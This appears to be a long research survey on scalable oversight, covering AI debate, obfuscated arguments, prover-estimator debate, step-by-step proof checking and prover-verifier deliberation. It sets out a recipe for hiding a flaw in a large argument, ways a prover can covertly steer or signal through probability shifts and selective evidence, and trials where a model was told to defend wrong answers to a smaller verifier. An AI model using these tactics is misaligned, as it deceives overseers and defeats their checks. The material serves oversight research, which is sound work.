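*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a remedy called cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has since moved to, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If the debater settled every detail in advance, the opponent has a fixed claim to attack; otherwise the debater will contradict itself, and the opponent can quote the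 contradiction to the judge.

This is close to rewinding a single prover, except that the opponent asks the questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that deleting the later messages from a language model's context has the same effect as saving a copy. Barnes and Christiano couldn't save copies of their human debaters, so they proposed, as one solution, bringing in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement.

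### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

So far, the prover has written its argument in steps that a person could judge, and the opponent has found the flaw by checking them all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this may be impractical because a model may solve a problem in a few steps that only another model can follow, while the version that people can follow is far too long to write.

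Suppose a model's argument has 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes 1,000 more, so the full explanation has a million steps. In a recursive debate, the prover writes only the first 1,000, and the opponent picks one to challenge. The prover explains that step, and the opponent picks a step in the explanation. The prover has then written 2,000 steps instead of a million. But the opponent has to identify which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong, and a prover can construct an argument in which neither of them can find the error.

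#### Debates about icebergs and trains

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in experiments where people debated physics questions before human judges, such as what happens to a ball on a string or a train on a circular track. They wanted judges who could follow an argument but not answer the question themselves, so they accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

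Debaters defending wrong answers used many tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make statements that were each true but misleading when taken together. The new rules let the other side challenge the step from those statements to the answer.

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a large argument for a wrong answer in which a few steps were false, but neither side could tell which ones. Both debaters knew the answer was wrong, but the honest one could only say that every step had a small chance of being false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they found no debate rule that prevented it.

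Honest arguments looked much the same to a judge. In two published examples, the debaters had written out about 30 claims each, less than half of the argument. The largest disagreement over any claim at the end of a branch was between about 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about such a claim, which is hard for someone who can't solve the problem.

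The published experiments include examples but no success rate, so we can't tell from them how often the strategy works, but they do show that people can use it on ordinary questions in plain language.

#### The recipe

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for building such an argument:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
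3. Make sure the claim is substantial enough to support your answer if the judge accepts it.
4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the claim is true and that your answer follows from it. Then defend each of these in the same way.

After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

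The method is easiest to follow in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, take a statement B that neither side can settle, and make two claims:

- If B is true, then F is true.
- If the claim above is true, then F is true.

Together they imply F, so one of them must be false. If B is true, the first claim is false; otherwise only the second is false. The opponent therefore has to know whether B is true to find the false claim. The prover can split each claim again with a new unknown statement. After 14 rounds there are 16,384 claims, exactly one of which is false, and a verifier who checks 300 at random has a 1.8% chance of finding it.

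#### A number with secret factors

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes, to illustrate the problem. In their example, the debate is about whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater runs a standard test that quickly shows RSA-2048 isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent that could reliably tell which one could find the factors. If the dishonest debater instead divides the possible factors into 10,000 ranges and claims that each contains no prime factor, at most two of its claims are false.

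The dishonest debater can then imitate the honest one by saying that the proof of the primality test must contain an error, but that it doesn't know where. Each debater now has a long argument and says that the other's contains a flaw it can't locate.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would lead a good debate to the wrong answer. The honest side could explain that mistakes in the proof of the test would be easy to find, while factors are hard to find, so failing to find a mistake is much stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. The physics arguments worried them more. An expert may trust an approach because it has worked on many similar problems, but can't easily turn that experience into steps for a judge.

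*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing whether the prover could know what it claims to know. The opponent chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the prover whether the product has a factor in a certain range. A prover that can't tell will sometimes answer wrongly, and the opponent can prove the error because it knows the factors. But for some puzzles, nobody knows how to create a realistic example together with its answer. A reader also objected that the fresh copy could say it doesn't know. The reply was that this would count against the prover only if the test problem and the original were equally hard, and that nobody had found a useful way to define "equally hard".

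#### Small enough or robust enough

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if random search would expose its flaws. The argument must be either small enough for the search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many flaws. The same conditions apply when a judge hears only one lawyer, with no opponent to point out flaws. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument that meets either condition.

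In complexity-theoretic terms, debate can settle far less when the debaters are realistic. Debaters with unlimited computing power can settle anything in PSPACE, and cross-examination extends this to claims whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano expect realistic debaters to settle only claims in the class MA, for which a prover can write out the whole proof and a verifier can check it in reasonable time using coin tosses.

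The compliance report is the easier kind. An opponent can find the error in step 214 by opening the sign-up form, and it can check the other steps one by one. The opponent would struggle if the prover claimed that a large program has no security holes and supported this with 10,000 claims, each that a particular part is safe. Both AIs might be sure that a program that large has a hole somewhere without knowing where.

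### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. In it, the opponent only has to give sensible probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The opponent, now called the estimator, says how likely each combination of them is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
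4. They repeat this until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

In each round, the prover gains points if the estimator's new probabilities show that its previous probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, and loses points if they show the opposite. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the new probabilities. The estimator's score is always the negative of the prover's.

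Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to guess the false one and be right one time in ten. The estimator can instead say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for the claim it picks, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. On average it gains nothing, so hiding the flaw from everyone no longer helps it.

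#### Why the argument has to be stable

Now suppose an honest prover offers ten claims that are all true, and a dishonest estimator gives the same answer as before. The estimator is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each of the ten, so the prover can earn at most 0.1 for exposing the lie. If each claim splits into ten more over four levels, with 10,000 claims at the bottom, the estimator can spread its error so thinly that the reward falls to about 1/10,000.

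The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If a conclusion needs all ten of its smaller claims to be true, ρ is 10.

Their example of a more stable argument is that most studies of a drug find that it works. Suppose two-thirds do. To overturn the majority, an estimator has to count a quarter of the favourable studies as wrong. If it doesn't identify which ones, each has a 1/4 probability of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

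The number of debates needed before training shows any useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With four levels, that is 256 debates if ρ is 4. If ρ is 10, it is 10,000, and the company might as well check everything at the bottom level.

#### What the theorem promises

Completeness means that an honest prover can guarantee itself a positive average reward against any estimator, provided it knows the right answer to every smaller claim and its argument is ρ-stable at every point the debate might reach. Soundness means that, for any prover, some estimator of comparable power keeps the prover's average reward low unless the prover's answers are usually right, whether or not its arguments are stable. If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects a true claim, which is safer than accepting a false one.

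This result has three practical limits. The guarantee is about average rewards, so a person can't use a single debate to decide whether to accept a particular report. The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims in each round. That factor is 128 for two claims and about ten billion for ten. Finally, the proof uses the true answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find one.

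The theorem changed in the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the definition of stability that had affected the main result of an earlier preprint.

#### Doubts about how far it helps

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare an obfuscated argument to a program with all its logic in one function, which probably has many bugs that even its author may not know how to find. They show that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They leave open how often there is enough such evidence, and whether a judge can tell that it is independent.

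Barnes, who had described the original problem, praised the mathematics in a comment on their post. But Barnes doubted that the protocol solves the examples from 2020, because the problem had always been how to accept good arguments that look like obfuscated ones. Rejecting everything that might be obfuscated is easy, and a protocol that accepts only stable arguments still rejects many good ones. Barnes thought it plausible, though, that honest debaters in the physics experiments could have found more stable arguments using independent lines of evidence.

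Another reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two similar models, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. A company that uses a small, trusted model to check a large one faces this risk.

Charlie Steiner raised the problem of biased judges. If people always rate cheerful claims as likely and gloomy ones as unlikely, the prover can lead the debate to a claim on which their answers contradict each other. The estimator then loses points either for disagreeing with people or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem and said it could make the result unsafe even if people judged every branch of the argument.

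#### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play this game with multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. The prover broke the claim that a certain answer was correct into smaller claims, and the estimator gave each a probability. The judge, a stronger model such as GPT-5 mini, ruled only on the simple claim at the end, going by the majority result of several checks.

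Both players started as copies of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters and trained for up to 100 rounds. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. The prover hardly changed during training. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

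Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that training will find the intended behaviour, and they consider the failure structural. Their experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that the models were too weak to divide a claim into relevant parts. They also didn't test the protocol on arguments with hidden flaws, so we learn little about whether it can handle obfuscation.

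### Winning honestly and steering the reader

Even when the right side wins, the debater chooses which true things the verifier reads. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is by picking evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. The verdict would be correct, but the verifier would also come away blaming maintenance, which nobody had checked. Similarly, a model trying to get a company to drop a supplier could cite only contracts with that supplier to prove that the company breaks the law.

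Holland and colleagues analyse a simple form of this in the debate protocol for uncertain judgements. The prover shifts every probability it reports slightly up or down, depending on the hidden fact it is conveying. If each shift is small enough, the opponent has no grounds to object and the prover wins about as often as it would without the shifts. The information conveyed grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift.

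The proven effect is very slow. For K = 1, the theorem on the prover's chance of winning covers shifts of less than 1/2,400. A prover would need nearly six million steps, ignoring constant factors, to reveal one yes-or-no fact this way. It could reveal as much in a single step by choosing which contracts to cite.

As a partial remedy, they let the opponent object to a steady drift over the last W steps as well as to a single wrong probability. With W = 100, the opponent can expose a drift about a tenth as large as before, but the verifier has to examine 100 steps to settle the objection. This catches a prover that always leans the same way, but not one that reports every probability accurately while selecting its evidence, so the lawyer would still have to ask whether other contracts support the same verdict.

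## How reliably people and models judge a single step

The lawyer must judge 300 steps in a random sample or one step in a debate, but neither method helps if the lawyer misjudges the steps. The theorems assume that the verifier either judges a chosen step correctly or errs at a known rate. People and models make too many mistakes to satisfy the first assumption, and the second is hard to satisfy because their error rates change with the kind of error and the length of the text.

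### Judges who saw one step each

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought, reports an early test of this kind of judging. The arguments were about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported this main claim with smaller claims, and each smaller claim with quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

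The judges did not have the review. Some saw the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the smaller ones were true. Others saw one smaller claim with its quotes. At least four people judged each step. An argument passed only if all its steps passed, and the average argument had about four steps.

When judges saw only the main claim, they guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, no better than chance. When they also saw the arguments, the results depended on how the researchers combined the judgements.

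| A step passes if | False claims rejected | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| even the most sceptical judge puts it above about 23% | 24 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| about three-quarters of judges put it above 50% | 16 of 25 | 12 of 24 |

The first rule appears to work well on false claims, but the researchers chose it after seeing the data because it gave the best results. Small changes to the rule made the verdicts much worse. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. A strict rule can reject a true claim because of one stray low estimate, while a looser rule accepts more false claims.

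Nine false claims passed under the second rule, and in eight of them the judges overlooked missing evidence. In one case, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The smaller claims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them connected the reviewer's excitement to the political statement, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotes from the review and no quote shows what is missing from an argument.

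The experiment was exploratory. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and arguments, and some judges saw several steps of the same argument. Still, it shows that splitting an argument into small pieces doesn't always make them easy to judge.

According to Zhang and colleagues' survey of later studies, model-written critiques help people find flaws they would otherwise miss. Explanations are riskier. In one fact-checking study, a model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. In another study, people questioned a single adviser who might be defending a wrong answer, and many of their mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A lawyer who finds step 214 unclear should therefore be wary of asking the prover to explain it, and might do better to ask another model what could be wrong with it.

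Careful judging also takes a long time. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps of AI-written solutions to competition problems for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). That is about 16 minutes per step, including three rounds of review. At that rate, 300 steps would take 80 hours.

### What models miss and what they wrongly reject

*Hard2Verify* contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were leading models in 2025. It was much harder than earlier tests. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58 out of 100 at finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark with mostly easier problems, but only 2.5 on *Hard2Verify*. The score combines accuracy on flawless solutions with accuracy on flawed ones, and is zero if either is zero.

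Weak models failed by approving almost everything. Judging by its scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of correct steps but recognised only 14% of wrong ones, so a spot check that relied on it would need a sample about seven times as large as one using a checker that caught every wrong step. GPT-5 did best, averaging 87% across correct and wrong steps. When asked only for the first wrong step, it averaged 71% across flawed and flawless solutions.

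The two tasks differ because Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. They therefore mark a judge wrong for accepting a valid deduction from a false premise, but a lawyer who judges each step assuming that what it cites is true should accept that deduction. Finding the first wrong step is closer to the lawyer's task.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tested newer models on 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts had decided which proofs were valid and where the others went wrong. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the model also gave a sound reason for it.

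| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |

These proofs are difficult to judge because Kong and colleagues kept ones on which a checking model had changed its verdict between attempts. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete reason for a quarter of its correct rejections. If a company used GPT-5.5 to choose which step a lawyer should read, the lawyer would often read the wrong step.

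The models also differ in what *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls strictness, a checker's overall tendency to accept or reject. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted, 88% had unjustified leaps, false claims, incomplete arguments or similar faults. Kong and colleagues suggest that models struggle to examine an argument as a whole.

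A company could make a lenient model stricter, but it would have to test whether the model then finds more real errors. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), small models missed flawed proofs more often than frontier models, by 13.3 percentage points on average, while their false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. One set of instructions reduced missed errors almost to zero for most models. But the data didn't include where the errors were, so the models may have rejected most proofs without finding what was wrong.

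#### Asking the same model again

Kong and colleagues also trained their own checker, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted the proof only if all eight runs accepted it. This raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81% to 79%.

These changes are small because the checker mostly made the same mistakes on each run. If the runs had been independent, each accepting a valid proof 81% of the time, all eight would have accepted it only 19% of the time. Eight independent runs would also have missed almost no flawed proofs, but the checker still missed 15%.

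In *Hard2Verify*, a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by the small model gpt-oss-20b was hardly better than a single judgement. Letting the model reason longer about each solution helped much more.

#### Objecting in one proof and not in another

Expert labels can be wrong too, so *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) used logic proofs that a program can check. Models had to judge whether each proof was correct and, if not, locate the first error.

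Their most worrying finding for spot checks is that models apply rules inconsistently. GPT-5 correctly objected to a step that turned "not (not A and C)" directly into "A or not C", because the proof language requires a separate line to remove the double negative. It accepted the same shortcut in another proof. A dishonest prover could exploit this by placing its error in a context where the model is likely to accept it.

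The content or length of an objection sometimes suggested that it was a false alarm. GPT-4.1 objected to one correct line, explained the supposed error over several paragraphs, and then concluded that the proof was right. DeepSeek-V3's mistaken objections averaged 424 characters, compared with 281 for its correct ones. A second reader could use these signs to decide which alarms to examine first, but these signs are too weak to justify dismissing an alarm.

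### The effect of length

Most of the proofs in this test had fewer than 50 lines, and length made little difference to the best models within that range. Arkoudas and Batzoglou then gave four leading models 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines.

| Model | Right verdict and first error, short proofs | The same, long proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 48% |
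| GPT-5.4 | not tested | 44% |

Only nine of the 50 long proofs contained an error, so a checker that called every proof correct would have given the right yes-or-no verdict 82% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 48% of the time and gave 26 wrong verdicts. At most nine of these can be missed errors, so it must have rejected at least 17 of the 41 correct proofs.

A very low rate of false alarms per line could produce this result. If a checker wrongly objects to one line in 1,000, independently each time, it passes a correct 30-line proof 97% of the time but a correct 839-line proof, the average length here, 43% of the time. The long proofs were also more intricate, with assumptions nested about five deep, so length may not be the only cause.

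A reader who judges one step at a time doesn't have to keep a thousand lines in mind, but each step must then contain, or point to, everything needed to judge it.

### When every step passes and the argument fails

Suppose a model argues that a company may keep customer records for 36 months.

| Step | Claim | Cites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every customer ticked a box agreeing to the storage terms | sign-up records |
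| 2 | The storage terms allow the company to keep records for 36 months | the storage terms |
| 3 | The law lets a company keep records for as long as the customer has agreed | text of the law |
| 4 | The company may keep every customer's records for 36 months | steps 1, 2, 3 |

A lawyer checks step 1 against the records and finds that every customer ticked the box. The current terms do specify 36 months, and step 3 states the law correctly. Another lawyer, who sees only the wording of the first three steps, agrees that step 4 follows, so all four steps pass.

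But the customers signed up in 2023, when the terms said 24 months, and the company changed the terms to 36 months in 2025. "The storage terms" means the old version in step 1 and the new one in step 2. The error is in step 4, which treats them as the same. The lawyer reading that step can't detect this from the text provided, so the lawyers' sensitivity to this kind of error is zero. A larger sample would not have helped, because between them they have read the entire argument.

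*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a similar shift in an AI-written solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. The solution first shows that a certain set of numbers can't contain both d and −d. It later uses this result as if it had shown that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. A reader who sees the later passage without the exact wording of the earlier result could easily miss the error.

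True sentences can also mislead. In Ought's experiment, one false claim was that a film features high-school activists. Its supporting quotes from a review were genuine and called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Clues to the characters' ages were scattered through the review, and the second expert had trouble finding a short quote to correct the impression.

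#### Cases that no step mentions

Suppose an AI-generated report shows in one step that customers who signed up on the website agreed to the terms, and in another that customers who used the app did too. It then concludes that all customers agreed, but some signed up by phone. Checking those two steps can't reveal the gap. A reader can notice it only at the conclusion, and only by thinking to ask whether there were other ways to sign up.

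Models often miss gaps in reasoning when they check a step. *Hard2Verify* describes a proof in which Claude Sonnet 4 divided the possible numbers into cases but left out one case. Seed-OSS-36B, the model checking the proof, approved the step. It also approved a step in another solution where Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that two expressions are equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere.

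The company can make omissions easier to find by requiring the model to state, as a step, that its cases are complete, such as "Every customer signed up on the website or in the app." That step is false if some customers signed up by phone, and a lawyer who reads it can check it against the customer register.

#### Errors that show up later

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, consider steps that look justified by everything before them but don't support what comes next. They prove that a checker that judges each step only by the text before it can't always find the earliest place where such a problem becomes visible. The proof compares two arguments whose steps all look equally well supported by the earlier text but differ in how well they fit what follows. The result follows almost directly from the definitions and doesn't show how common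 such cases are.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that made a conceptual mistake about exponential decay in steps 6 to 9 of its solution. When the model looked for the error, it picked step 10, rewrote the solution from there, and got the same wrong answer. It got the right answer only after it went back and replaced step 6.

Wang and colleagues therefore check both whether the earlier text supports each step and whether that step supports the next one. Where these checks disagree, they divide the passage into smaller pieces and check again. A lawyer could do something similar by reading each sampled step together with one of the later steps that cite it. In the argument about storage terms, reading steps 1 and 4 together might prompt the lawyer to ask which version the customers had accepted.

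Reading later steps can also prevent false alarms. The instructions for *OPV* (2025), a model trained to check long solutions, warn that a step may look wrong until a later one corrects it. For example, a solution may produce two answers to an equation and discard the invalid one several lines later.

### Checkers that learn from their mistakes

A company that can't afford enough lawyers might train a model to judge steps as they would. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies how well such a checker can learn. The checker receives arguments one at a time. For each, it identifies the first wrong step or reports that there is none, then receives the correct answer. The arguments can come in any order, and the model that writes them can adapt to the checker's verdicts.

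The theory counts accepted wrong steps and rejected correct steps separately. The company sets a limit on how many wrong steps the checker may ever accept, and the checker tries to make as few mistakes as possible within that limit. Balcan and colleagues define a measure of how hard the rules are to learn and prove that it gives exactly the best achievable trade-off.

Allowing a checker to miss one more error can sometimes prevent any number of false alarms. Suppose contracts contain 1,000 standard clauses, exactly one of which is unlawful, and the checker doesn't know which. If it must never accept the unlawful clause, it has to reject each clause the first time it appears, which could mean 999 false alarms. If it may make one such mistake, it can accept every clause until it learns that it has accepted the unlawful one, then reject only that clause, with no false alarms. In the compliance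 report, however, the one error it misses could be the error in step 214.

Missed errors do more harm when a model uses the checker to build an argument. Suppose a model's next step is right only 10% of the time. With a perfect checker, it could still build a correct 100-step argument by retrying each step until one passed, which would take about ten attempts per step. But if the checker accepts every correct step and also 1% of wrong ones, about 8% of the accepted steps will be wrong, because there are nine times as many wrong attempts as right ones. A 100-step argument built this way would almost certainly contain an error. After a mistaken rejection, the model usually just has to try again.

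The theory assumes that correctness is local, meaning that an expert can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. It also assumes that the company is choosing from a set of possible checkers that includes one that always agrees with the expert. The checker can read everything up to the step in question, whereas the lawyer usually reads only what the step cites. After the first wrong step, the checker can give any verdict under the theory, so the theory's guarantees don't cover a step picked at random from the middle of an argument that may already have gone wrong.

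Balcan and colleagues also note that their model doesn't require an argument to make progress towards its goal. A list of true but irrelevant statements would pass. This may be acceptable when the checker is meant to stop unsafe actions in a plan, but a compliance report has to establish its conclusion.

### Writing steps that a reader can judge alone

Barkallah and colleagues propose a format called pseudo-formal proof, which is written in ordinary language but organised like a computer-checked proof. It consists of short modules, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument from one to the other. Each module must cite every other module whose conclusion it uses, and these citations can't form a loop. The modules are also arranged in a hierarchy, so a definition at the top of a section applies to everything under it.

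To check a module, the reader gets its full text, the definitions and assumptions it inherits, and the premises and conclusions of the modules it cites. The reader assumes that the cited conclusions are true, but checks that the module meets the conditions for using them. In the Olympiad example, the checking model was given "can't contain both d and −d" alongside the passage that treats it as a stronger claim, and it detected the difference.

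Barkallah and colleagues proved that if modules are short, cite few others and sit in a shallow hierarchy, the amount of text needed for each check doesn't grow with the length of the proof. They also observed this in experiments where a model rewrote existing proofs as modules and then checked each one separately.

They compared this method with having the same model read the original proof. On 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors, one run of the new method found 66% of the errors, while reading the original found 54%. About three-quarters of the objections were correct with either method. On the *Hard2Verify* solutions, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the new one flagged 28% fewer correct steps as wrong.

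Checking is unreliable even in this format. On 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected errors, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. Grading each original step on its own did worse than the full method, which suggests that the rewriting matters as well as the division into parts. But the rewriting can introduce or hide mistakes, so the researchers had a model compare the new version with the original. They suggest training models to write in this format from the start.

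Barkallah and colleagues tested the format only on mathematics, but it could suit the compliance report. Step 214 might become the following module.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | "Agree" means ticking a box next to a sentence that states the storage period |
| Source | sign-up form, version of March 2025, with the full page attached |
| Conclusion | everyone who signed up with this form agreed to 36 months |

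A separate module would have to show that every customer under contract 17 signed up with this version of the form. The lawyer no longer has to guess what "agree" means or which form the step refers to, and can see from the attached page that the form has no such box.

The definitions need special care because the model could choose one that makes its conclusion easy to reach, such as one that counts silence as agreement. A single definition may apply to thousands of modules, so there should be few enough definitions for the lawyer to write, or at least read, them all. Modules whose claim is that nothing has been left out are harder to deal with, because if the report needs one for each contract, a false one is as easy to miss in a random sample as the original step 214.

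## Trying the whole procedure on arguments whose answers are known

The lawyer's chance of catching a false report depends on which steps the lawyer reads, how well the lawyer judges them and how the model answers questions about them. Experimenters can measure the combined effect by running the whole procedure on arguments they know to be right or wrong and counting the mistakes. Few have done so with long arguments, and in most trials so far a model played the lawyer.

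### Questioning a model about exam answers

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model question another about its answers to multiple-choice exams, a procedure they call Prover-Verifier Deliberation.

1. The prover picks an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims.
2. The verifier, usually a smaller model, accepts the argument, rejects it or asks about the weakest claim.
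3. The prover replies, and may change its answer.
4. They repeat this until the verifier accepts or rejects. Reaching the limit of 12 turns counts as a rejection.

An answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it. In one example, the prover argued that designing a test for a retrovirus starts with converting the virus's RNA to DNA for sequencing. The verifier objected that modern machines can read RNA directly. The prover replied that conversion is the standard practice in clinics, and the verifier accepted. The answer was right, but the verifier had judged the reply using only its existing knowledge.

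Sedoc and colleagues state that "formal soundness and completeness guarantees do not transfer" to this procedure, because models make mistakes as both prover and verifier. They also assume an honest prover that defends its best answer. The theorems on questioning a model require checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, and this verifier does no such checks. The results are therefore averages over the particular questions tested.

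They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test covering many subjects.

| Prover and verifier | Answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84% | 52% |
| The same, with Haiku told to challenge by default | 65% | 90% | 61% |
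| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 98% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 97% | 91% |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59% | 31% |

High accuracy among accepted answers doesn't prove the verifier is any good. Flash-Lite's accepted answers were 97% correct, but so were 91% of those it rejected, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was usually right. The figures can also change a lot between runs. In another run of the first pair, reported in the same paper, Haiku accepted only 55% of the answers, and 94% of those were correct.

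On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers Haiku accepted were less accurate than the rest, though the difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. Measuring this reversal requires knowing which answers were right, as the same researchers say in their later paper, although they first described it as a warning sign that a user could notice without that knowledge. A company would therefore have to test its verifier on questions with known answers to find out whether those questions are too hard for it.

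A simpler method, asking Sonnet each question eight times, did at least as well on GPQA Diamond. All eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. This took eight model calls per question, compared with three to six for the two Sonnet and Haiku runs in the table. But the two methods made partly different mistakes, since Sonnet was unanimous but wrong on 12 questions, and deliberation did not accept an answer on eight of them.

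### When the prover defends a wrong answer

In their later paper on human–AI deliberation, Zhang and colleagues sorted the results by whether the prover's first answer was right, which is closer to what soundness and completeness measure. For the Sonnet and Haiku pair on GPQA Diamond, they used the run in which Haiku accepted 55% of the answers.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
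|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

They also tested a dishonest prover. They gave Sonnet the right answer to each GPQA Diamond question and told it to defend a wrong one, without telling Haiku, the verifier. Haiku accepted the wrong answer 12 times out of 198, or 6%. In a second version, they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and that the verifier was a smaller model. Haiku then accepted 18 wrong answers, or 9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

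These rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, so a model's deliberate errors may be easier to catch than its honest ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because there were just 47 honest mistakes and they were probably on harder questions, while the dishonest prover also had to defend wrong answers to easy ones.

Zhang and colleagues point out that they tried only two deceptive strategies, but soundness has to hold for every strategy. A prover trained over many attempts to get past Haiku might do much better than one that was only instructed to.

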